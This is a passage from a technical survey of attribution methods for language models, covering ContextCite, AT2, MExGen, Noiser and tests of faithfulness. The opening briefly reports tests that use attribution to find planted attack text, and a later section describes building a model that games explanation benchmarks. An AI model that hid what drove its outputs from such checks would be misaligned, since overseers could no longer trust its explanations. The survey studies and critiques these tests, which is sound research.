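The planted text ranked highest in most of these tests. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 attacks. The paper's summary figure of more than 95% fits only the Llama result.

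Low scores are harder to interpret. Given a long article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and asked which party he represented, Llama-3-8B correctly answered the Liberal Party. The top sentence scored just 0.04, which corresponds to a 4% increase in the odds. The model may have learned the answer during training and not needed the article. The information may also have been redundant, since an article about a party leader is likely to mention his party many times.

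*ContextCite* lists both situations as limitations. Redundancy can shrink the scores quickly. If five sentences state the same fact and any one of them produces the full effect, the Shapley value of each is one fifth of the effect. A linear fit that counts all versions equally gives each sentence one sixteenth, before the penalty reduces it further, because a sentence makes a difference only in the rare versions where the other four are missing. The office worker who sees no highlighted source for a figure could wrongly conclude that the report doesn't contain it. A run with the whole context removed would help. If the answer stays probable, the model did not need the report, and if its probability collapses, the evidence is somewhere in the report.

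### Learning the effects of removal in advance

ContextCite starts from scratch with every new context. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the removals once, during training, and then use attention weights to predict what removals would do to new texts. The score that their method, AT2, gives to part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

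$A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention weight from the answer to part $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, summed over the tokens of the part and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts.

The method uses coefficients because heads differ so much. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football player's field goals by listing distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head had high attention weights on these three numbers in the source text, while two others had high weights on words with no apparent connection to the answer. A plain average over all heads mixes useful weights with useless ones, and in this example it gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

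To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry removed random parts of each of 2,000 training texts 32 times, and adjusted the coefficients until the predicted effects correlated as closely as possible with the measured ones. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, attributing an answer took less than half the time of a single forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B. ContextCite needs 32 runs per context, so it uses as many runs as the training after about 2,000 contexts.

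AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each text, and coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 on a model that writes out its reasoning, to find which steps the final answer depended on.

AT2 needs access to the attention weights, and a different model needs new coefficients. More importantly, an AT2 score only predicts the effect of removing text from the user's document, without actually removing any. The score also doesn't show whether the document is very unlike the training texts, which could make the prediction less reliable. Removing a few passages and measuring the effect would check the prediction with little computation.

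In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim for closed models. They collect prompts and responses from such a model and train a network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A second, smaller network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the response. Once trained, it needs no further queries to the closed model.

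Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory, a network trained to recognize matching pairs may well select a retrieved sentence that names the city, because the sentence fits the answer. The attribution would then be corroborative (the sentence supports the answer) rather than contributive (the sentence led the model to produce it).

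### From sentences to words, and from text to numbers

For a report of 100 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out needs 100 removals to score the sentences, or 2,000 to score the words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that gets word-level detail with fewer removals. It scores the sentences, splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores the remaining sentences together with these smaller parts. If it splits three of the 100 sentences into words, the second round scores 97 sentences and 60 words, which brings the total to 257 removals.

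Sentences that score low in the first round are not examined further. For larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used leave-one-out in that round to save time, so both of the patient's mentions of chest pain could be excluded at that stage.

The finer round can use any of three methods. The first is leave-one-out again. The second, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at once and limits the number of altered texts to about five or ten times the number of units. The third, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing only a unit and a few of its close neighbours. In tests that deleted up to 20% of a text in order of the scores, C-LIME and L-SHAP usually did best, but leave-one-out was close behind. For summaries by Llama-3-8B on one dataset, the results were 22.4, 22.2 and 22.1, where higher is better.

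MExGen can also work without probabilities, which matters for closed chatbots. It has the model generate a new answer from the altered text and measures how similar that answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any function that turns an output into a number for this purpose a scalarizer. In a diagram in their paper, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born. With the whole context, it answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the relevant sentence, it answers "Not in the context", which has a similarity of 0.01 to the original answer. When only the words "and raised" are removed, it answers "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is only 0.4, although the birthplace is the same. A similarity score therefore depends on wording as well as content.

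The two approaches can rank the parts of a text quite differently. For news summaries, scores from BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their word embeddings, had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with scores from log-probabilities. On a question-answering task, the correlation was 0.47. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when they are available.

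They also compared MExGen with the models' self-explanations. They numbered the units of an article and asked the model to list the ones that had mattered most for its summary. MExGen's rankings did better in the deletion tests in every case. With log-probabilities, MExGen scored about twice as high as the self-explanations of Granite-3.3, a small IBM model. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the scores on one dataset were 14.1 for MExGen and 13.5 for the self-explanations. This smaller difference may be due to the better model or to the text-only scalarizer, which also narrowed the gap for Granite.

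In a human evaluation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed heatmaps of news articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and asked which one better explained how the model had produced its summary. Of the participants, 57% chose the heatmap that used BERTScore and 35% chose the one that used log-probabilities. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose log-probabilities. Participants also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally well in the automated tests.

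The practitioners' preference differed from the results of those tests, in which log-probabilities had held up best across different ways of measuring the output. The practitioners couldn't see what drove the model, so their votes measure only how plausible the highlights looked to them. They also work with language models, so a patient or a loan applicant might judge differently.

### Interactions between parts

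These methods all give each part of the input a single score. A fuller description of "not good" would give −0.5 for "not", +2 for "good" and a further −3.5 when both are present. For the two sentences about chest pain, it would give +1 for each sentence and a further −1 when both are present. The −1 shows that the sentences duplicate each other, which two separate scores cannot show.

The interactions that matter are hard to find because there are so many possible groups. A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and there are even more larger groups. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, both rely on only a few of these groups having much effect. SPEX chooses its removal patterns so that the sparse Fourier transform, a signal-processing technique, can recover the few strong interactions without testing every group. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the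 model's outputs for randomly altered texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because a strong interaction among several parts usually comes with noticeable effects from smaller groups within it, which can be found first when fitting the trees.

An interaction score could support a more useful explanation for the patient: "Either of these two sentences would have been enough." But it also gives readers more to take in, and a heatmap has no obvious way to show a score shared by two parts of the text.

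### Changing words without removing them

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, leave every token in place and disturb its embedding. Take the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which the model continues with "basketball". Their method, Noiser, has three steps:

1. For each token, find the largest amount of random noise that its embedding can take before the model's prediction changes. A binary search does this by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts.
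2. Take the smallest of these amounts.
3. Add that much noise to each token in turn, and use the drop in the probability of "basketball" as the token's score.

If "LeBron" can tolerate a noise level of 0.2 and "the" can tolerate 0.9, Noiser uses 0.2 for both. It draws the noise at random 10 times, which makes the scores more stable. Noiser does not need gradients, but it needs access to the embeddings, so it can't run on a closed chatbot.

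Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report that Noiser was more faithful than nine other methods on six models and three tasks. On biographies from Wikipedia, Noiser averaged 5.58, and occlusion, a close relative of leave-one-out, came second with 3.67. Their measure of faithfulness blanks out random portions of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score. This may favour Noiser, which also works by disturbing embeddings.

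Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a token with one of those whose embeddings are closest to its own. They need only the model's answers, not access to its internals. Chatbots usually pick words at random to some extent, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. Rauba and colleagues therefore collect many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, and test whether the two groups differ from each other more than the original answers differ among themselves. They compare answers by meaning, so "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same.

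In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the model turned out to be sensitive to the client's name. Leave-one-out would test the effect of removing the name, but someone checking for bias usually wants to know the effect of replacing it with a different one.

### Texts with holes in them

Removing text creates inputs that hardly anyone would write. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the removal takes away a fact about Charlie and adds a false one about John. The score for the middle sentence includes both effects.

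More generally, language models learn from mostly complete texts, so their output for a damaged text may partly reflect the damage. ContextCite's random versions lack half of the sentences on average, so the model in the Antarctica example received about 49 scattered sentences at a time. Leave-one-out and C-LIME stay much closer to the original text, but this makes them worse at detecting redundancy, and it is hard to avoid both problems at once. If four sentences state the same fact and C-LIME never removes more than three units at once, at least one of the four always remains to support the answer, so all four look unimportant. ContextCite removes all four in about one version out of 16, or about twice in 32 runs.

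It also matters what takes the place of the missing part. Consider "The film was not good", with "good" as the word to be scored:

| Change | Resulting text | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | "The film was not." | a broken sentence |
| placeholder | "The film was not ___." | a sentence with a visible gap |
| rewriting | "The film was not bad." | a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning |

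Each version can lead to a different output and therefore a different score for "good". Rewriting produces the most natural text, but it adds new content, so the score describes the difference between "good" and "bad" rather than the contribution of "good" alone. Similarly, in the loan example, deleting "self-employed" shows how the model treats an application that doesn't mention employment, while replacing it with "salaried" shows how the model treats a different applicant.

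AT2 keeps the tokens in the text but masks them so that the model cannot use them in any layer. The remaining sentences keep their positions, whereas deletion moves them closer together. Masking does not solve the problem with Charlie, since the model still reads "He" without access to his name.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues designed Noiser in response to this weakness. They argue that limiting the noise keeps the input within the range of the model's training data. However, the limit depends on whether the prediction stays the same, and a prediction can stay the same even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. An embedding with added noise also doesn't correspond to any word, and the same objection applies to the path in Integrated Gradients.

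### What 100 sentences cost

For a context of 100 sentences with about 20 tokens each, the methods need roughly these numbers of model runs:

| Method | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, by sentence | 101 | probabilities or text |
| Exact Shapley values | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | probabilities or text |
| LIME with default settings | thousands | probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | probabilities |
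| MExGen with leave-one-out, three sentences split into words | 258 | probabilities or text |
| MExGen with C-LIME, sentences only | 500 to 1,000 | probabilities or text |
| AT2 | less than half of one, after about 64,000 for training | attention weights |
| Noiser, one output token | at least 40,000 | embeddings |

The figure for Noiser is based on a minimum of 20 runs per token, 10 for the binary search and 10 for the random draws. The method suits short prompts much better than long reports.

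A run takes less computation when probabilities are available, because the model can score an existing answer in one pass. With text-only access, it has to write a new answer each time, token by token, and the user pays for every token. The altered texts do not depend on each other, so a company with enough hardware can process ContextCite's 32 versions at the same time. The software can also reuse the same runs for every statement in the answer. If the office worker asks about a second figure in a summary, it only has to fit a new surrogate to the existing results.

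## How attributions are tested for faithfulness

Two methods can score the same word with opposite signs, as leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients do for "good" in "not good". A heatmap looks equally convincing whichever method produced it, so researchers need other ways to find out whether the scores reflect what drove the output. Most tests change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the scores.

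### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. (Explainer-faithfulness, meaning how accurately a sentence reports the scores behind it, is a separate property.)

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain each of a model's predictions. Its explanations sound like something a person would say, but nothing in its training makes them match the model's reasoning.

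A faithful attribution can look wrong when the model relies on an odd detail. In Sundararajan and colleagues' tests, a classifier relied on the name "charles" in a question, so a heatmap that highlights the name is faithful even though it looks like a mistake.

Researchers sometimes measure plausibility and call it faithfulness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on a small sentiment classifier and defined faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction. Integrated Gradients did well because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A program that looked up words in a list of positive adjectives would also have done well, without running the classifier.

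*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for the correct answer. It measures plausibility by an explanation's overlap with these marks, and faithfulness with separate metrics. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that the evidence people mark does not necessarily score well on the faithfulness metrics.

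A language model can also replace the human judge. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a large model the top-scoring half of the words in a prompt and had it predict the explained model's output. They present this "answerability" test as a measure of plausibility. The judge can predict "basketball" from "LeBron" and "sport" whether or not the explained model relied on those words.

### Why there is no ground truth

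Nobody has a list of the correct attribution scores for a real language model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. Human labels describe what the model should have relied on. If a chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait a week, a doctor would mark "chest pain" as the important phrase, but the patient needs to know what led to the wrong advice.

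Better decisions by users do not prove that an attribution is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

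Without ground truth, tests have to rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain them identically.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

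All three are open to dispute. The first would disqualify AttnLRP, whose scores can change when a programmer regroups a model's multiplications. The phrase "not good" violates the third, because the effect of "good" depends on "not".

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful at all.

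### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes parts of the input one at a time, highest-scoring first, and records the target after each step. If the ranking is good, the target falls early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the target rise early. The area under the curve of recorded values summarizes each test as a single number.

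Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, and removing three words one at a time, in the order a heatmap ranks them, lowers it to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing them in reverse order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Both orders end at 0.1 because the same three words are gone, but the average is 0.27 for the heatmap's order and 0.53 for the reverse. A lower average is better.

For generated text, Nguyen adds that the test should alter only the parts of the input that can receive scores, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same target that the scores explain. If the scores explain an existing answer, the test has to measure the probability of that answer, because letting the model write a new one would test a different claim.

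Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests of Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B. Each test altered 12 tokens and compared the attribution ranking with five random orders. The ranking beat random order for 91% of the explained tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, although the attributions did not satisfy completeness. The completeness residual was at most weakly correlated with the ranking's margin over random order (−0.26 under deletion and −0.22 under insertion).

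Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so passing one supports the ranking but not the size of any score. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 put three words in the same order as scores of 40, 2 and 1, so both sets get the same result, even though at most one of them can add up to the right total.

Beating a random order is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A rule that uses no information about the model and ranks every noun and verb above every "the" and comma would probably beat it for many texts, because deleting content words changes the model's output more.

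### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two faithfulness metrics in ERASER, evaluate a set of highlighted words instead of a full ranking. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the model's prediction for the whole text and $r$ is the highlighted part, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted part. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should be enough for the prediction. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

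The patient's message, in which either mention of chest pain is enough for an urgency score of 1, shows how the metrics differ:

| Highlighted text | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| one mention of chest pain | 0 | 0 |
| both mentions | 1 | 0 |
| the whole message | 1 | 0 |
| an unrelated sentence | 0 | 1 |

Highlighting only one mention is sufficient but not comprehensive, because if that mention is removed, the other can take its place. Highlighting the whole message gets a perfect score on both metrics but explains nothing, so a fair comparison has to limit how much text a method may highlight.

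Limiting how many words a method can highlight does not prevent poor explanations from scoring well. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) let each method highlight 10% of a text. They trained a detector to classify each input as an intact text, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. Their program returned the original model's prediction for intact texts, full confidence in the prediction for the highlighted words alone, and no confidence in it for the remaining words.

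On film reviews, building a detector for fragments into the model raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best method, had reached without the detector. The predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed almost the same. Developers don't normally build such a detector into a model, but the experiment shows that the metrics depend on how a model treats fragments, which can differ between models that behave alike on intact texts.

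Hsia and colleagues discuss two proposed remedies for unnatural inputs. One is to retrain the model on texts without the highlighted words, but this produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The other is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, which is of little use for explaining a chatbot that has already been trained.

### The flaw in Soft-NC and Soft-NS

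Two newer metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, are softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores themselves instead of a cut-off. For Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the input, and otherwise zeros replace its embedding. For Soft-NC, the same word has an 80% chance of removal. Each metric compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

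$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

$D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and $D_0$ is that distance when the whole input is zero. Higher scores are better for both metrics.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a method can do well on Soft-NS and Soft-NC just by giving every word a high score. High scores keep more words in Soft-NS, which leaves the output closer to the original, and remove more words in Soft-NC, which moves the output further away.

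Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In an invented example, method A scores the two words of a text 0.64 and 0.04, and method B scores them 0.8 and 0.6. Both rank the same word first, but A keeps 0.68 words on average while B keeps 1.4. For a target share of one half, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ for A changes its scores to 0.8 and 0.2, and setting $\alpha = 2$ for B changes its scores to 0.64 and 0.36. Each method then keeps one word on average, and they differ only in how they divide that average between the two words. Huang and Chan make this adjustment for target shares from 5% to 95% and compare the areas under the curves.

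They tested the methods on two decoder-only models, Llama and Mistral. The table shows how the ranking on long film reviews changed for five of eight methods. The original ranks come from Llama, and the corrected ranks come from the two models:

| Method | Average words kept before correction | Original Soft-NS rank | Corrected ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 2 | 8 and 8 |
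| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Attention | 17 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

When the metric was corrected for how many words each method kept, random scores fell from second place to last. Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect, rose from last to first or second. The original ranking therefore depended heavily on the number of words kept. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used an uncorrected metric of this kind to rank Noiser above nine other methods, so its lead may partly reflect the average size of its scores.

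Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average corrected Soft-NC across the five datasets for both models. On corrected Soft-NS, it ranked seventh of nine for both, and no method clearly led. For one of the models, its Soft-NC lead depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions, which produced values several times larger than most of the others. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would drop to fourth. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by its results on these same metrics, whereas most competing methods ran with default settings.

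Some tests remain uninformative even after the correction. On short film reviews, random scores came first on corrected Soft-NC for one model and second for the other. Huang and Chan report that the attribution methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remain. They could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The results for random scores have also changed since *Grad-ELLM*, where they came second on both corrected metrics for Llama.

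### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested the more basic requirement that scores should depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in progressively more layers, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't explain what the trained weights do. The gradient of $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, for example, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when the weights do.

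A companion test trains the same network on data with shuffled labels and checks whether the heatmaps change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular image methods, including Guided Backpropagation, do not depend on the model's weights or training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the weight test, explains that this can go unnoticed because an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph, produces a coherent-looking map that has nothing to do with the model's decision. For text, the list of positive adjectives would fail the same way, because it highlights the same words for every model.

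Passing the weight test shows only that the scores respond to the weights. A random number generator seeded with the weights would pass. Real methods may also pass for the wrong reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a heatmap could change because of that noise.

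Failing the test does not prove that an attribution method is unfaithful either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depended on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to remove this dependence.

### Planted cues

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested attribution methods on tasks that come close to supplying a ground truth. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object determined each model's label. The methods highlighted that object.

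A developer could test an attribution method on text by training a loan classifier on data in which the word "lantern" appears in every refused application and no others. If adding or removing "lantern" then reverses the classifier's decisions, a faithful method should give the word a high score.

Checking whether the planted text influenced the model's response is an essential first step. In the ContextCite test where the model refused to summarize the article even without the planted text, a low score for that text would not have been an error.

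Finding "lantern" shows that a method can find one strong, isolated cue. Leave-one-out would pass this test, although it misses redundant evidence, and so would a method that only highlighted rare words. The test would be harder to pass by accident if it used several different cues, including common words and cues that work only in combination.

Researchers can also insert text that is irrelevant to the correct answer. In one passage from LongRA, a dataset that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used, a traveller lands in Japan and stays in the capital, and the model has to supply "Tokyo". A sentence about a bad dream separates the two clues. A method that gives this sentence a high score looks wrong, but the score would be faithful if the sentence did distract the model.

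### Disagreement between methods

Researchers usually measure disagreement between two sets of attribution scores by their rank correlation, or by the share of top-five words they have in common. Hsia and colleagues note that popular methods highlight substantially different words. This fits You and colleagues' tests on BERT, where correlations with leave-one-out were mostly low.

Comparable figures for current generative models are harder to find, but Huang and Chan's results show that methods differ widely in how many words their scores would keep. For the same reviews and the same Llama model, the average was 8 words for Value Zeroing and 62 for Grad-ELLM, so a Value Zeroing heatmap would be nearly blank and a Grad-ELLM heatmap mostly coloured.

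Nguyen's Integrated Gradients rankings correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.63 when the target or the fixed part of the text changed. Rankings from two methods that correlate at 0.5 may therefore differ no more than one method's rankings do when an analyst switches from log-probability to probability.

Disagreement between two sets of scores proves an error only if both are meant to measure the same quantity. If two programs estimate Shapley values for the same target, input parts and baseline but return different numbers, at least one is inaccurate. Kancharla found that SHAP scores varied from run to run, which indicates an error if only the random sample changed. The scores also varied with the background data, but those differences don't prove an error because the background data serve as the baseline, and changing the baseline changes the quantity being estimated.

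Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one mention of chest pain, while a Shapley value measures that mention's share of the total, so scores of 0 and 0.5 can both be exact. Averaging the two heatmaps would give 0.25, which measures neither quantity.

Agreement between attribution methods does not prove that they are faithful either. Leave-one-out and gradient times input agree perfectly on "not good", but neither shows that "good" raises the score when it stands alone.

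### Judging removal methods by removal tests

Many attribution methods remove parts of the input, and so do most faithfulness tests. This gives leave-one-out an advantage in a deletion test, because it picks the word whose removal lowers the target most, and the test removes that word and measures the drop. The advantage is guaranteed only for the first word, because the effect of later removals depends on how words interact. This is why leave-one-out could do worse than relevance propagation on BERT.

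Huang and Chan argue that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit in deletion and insertion tests that track the prediction's probability, because it directly measures the effect of blanking out a token. Their own tests tracked how often the predicted label changed, which weakens this advantage. Value Zeroing had the best average on deletion for Llama and the second best for Mistral, but on insertion it ranked only third of nine for Llama and sixth for Mistral.

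Whether the circularity matters depends on the claim. If the office worker wants to know whether the summary's figure would become less likely without a certain passage, removing the passage is the right test, and a removal method should do well on it. The circularity is a problem when someone takes the same result as evidence of how the model used the intact report, because the method and the test both rely on the model's response to a damaged text.

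A faithfulness test is more independent when it uses a different kind of change from the attribution method being tested. If the method identifies important words by deleting them, the test can replace those words with fluent alternatives, or use a model with a planted cue. Developers should also tune a method on one metric and evaluate it on another. Huang and Chan's additional deletion and insertion tests use metrics that Grad-ELLM was not tuned on, and Grad-ELLM did not have the best average on either model in those tests.

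## What attribution scores cannot tell you about a model's behaviour

Deletion tests show how a model's output changes when words are removed, but people reading a heatmap often want to know what would happen if the words were different. A loan applicant may conclude from a strongly negative score for "self-employed" that another type of employment would have helped, or from a positive score for their income that a higher income would have helped more. Neither conclusion follows, because an attribution score describes the difference between the input and a baseline, and the model may respond differently to small changes to the input.

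### One score, two slopes

Suppose a model has a single input, the applicant's income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant's actual income is 1. Here are two models it could be:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the change in output, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give income a score of 1 in both models. But the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. Raising the income to 1.1 raises the output of $f$ to 1.1 and lowers the output of $g$ to 0.77. An applicant therefore can't tell from the positive score whether waiting for a pay rise would help.

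The same trick works for any score and any slope. Consider

$$h(x) = ax + c\,x(1 - x)$$

The second term is zero at both the baseline and the input, so the score is $a$ whatever the value of $c$. The slope at the input is $a - c$, which can be any number. If $a = 0$ and $c = 3$, income gets a score of zero, even though any small change in income changes the output.

### The theorem and its premises

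Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. The theorem has four premises:

- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It has to include models that behave differently near the input but still get the same scores, as $f$ and $g$ do. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. A class that contains only linear models does not, because the score then reveals the slope.
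- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, meaning that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. This is a property of the method, and the model itself can be as curved as it likes.
- The user wants to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output.

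Under these conditions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for answering the user's question. Any rule that uses the score of 1 and answers "raising income raises the output" with probability $q$ is right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities always add up to 1, and a coin that lands on "raises" with probability $q$ does equally well without using the score.

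When there are several features, completeness fixes only the total of their scores, so a method could in principle use one feature's score to report a slope and adjust another score to keep the total right. The premise of linearity limits this freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider complete methods that also give zero to any feature that never affects the output. If a model uses only one feature, such a method must give that feature the whole change in output from the baseline. If the method is also linear, the same holds for each part of a model that adds up separate functions of income, age and savings. Each score then depends only on its function's values at the baseline and at the input, so it doesn't reflect the function's slope, as in the one-feature example.

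### Recourse, spurious features and repeated evaluation

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person looks for a change to the input that would lead to a better decision, as the loan applicant does. In spurious-feature detection, a developer checks whether the model's output depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name.

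For the second task, a score can make a feature's effect on the output look smaller or larger than it is. In the function $h$ with $a = 0$, a feature has a score of zero but can still affect the output. In the saturation example, $\min(1, x)$, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 even though a small change to it would not affect the output.

The paper's experiments cover eight datasets of tables and images but no text, so they don't show how often the problem arises in language models.

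Bilodeau and colleagues also note that once someone has stated the task precisely, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can do better than many complicated attribution methods. In the income example, two runs are enough to show that $g$ gives a lower output for an income of 1.1 than for an income of 1.

When there are many possible changes, the developer can test a random sample of them. If at least 10% of all realistic variants of an application would reverse the decision, the probability that 30 randomly chosen variants all leave it unchanged is at most $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. So if none of the 30 reverses the decision, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of realistic variants would.

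Repeated evaluation requires someone to decide which variants are realistic. If an application says "salaried" but still describes the applicant's own business, the contradiction may itself affect the model's output. Unlike the bank, the applicant usually can't run these tests.

### Replacing a word

The theorem concerns inputs that can change continuously, like income, so "near the input" has no obvious meaning for text. A user who asks about behaviour near a text usually has a particular replacement in mind. The same difficulty then appears in a simpler form, as in this invented example of two models that score loan applications:

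| Employment in the application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 0 | 0 |
| "self-employed" | −1 | −1 |
| "salaried" | +2 | −3 |

If everything else in the application stays fixed, leave-one-out and Shapley values both give "self-employed" a score of −1 in models A and B. Replacing "self-employed" with "salaried" raises the output by 3 points in model A and lowers it by 2 points in model B. No calculation on the scores can distinguish the two models, because neither method ran them on "salaried".

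This argument applies to any method that only removes parts of the text, whether or not the method satisfies completeness or linearity. That includes ContextCite, whose surrogate need not satisfy either. Rauba and colleagues' method for closed models avoids the problem for the replacement words it tries, because it runs the model with those words in place.

### "Can fail" and "does fail"

The theorem shows that there are models for which the scores mislead, but not that training often produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that, under their theory, the structure a model gains from training could still make the scores more reliable. For example, if trained models were mostly close to linear between the baseline and the input, a positive score would usually come with a positive slope.

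Taimeskhanov and Garreau's analysis helps to make this objection precise. They show that for a smooth model, any method that is complete and linear, and gives zero to features without influence, produces scores of the form

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

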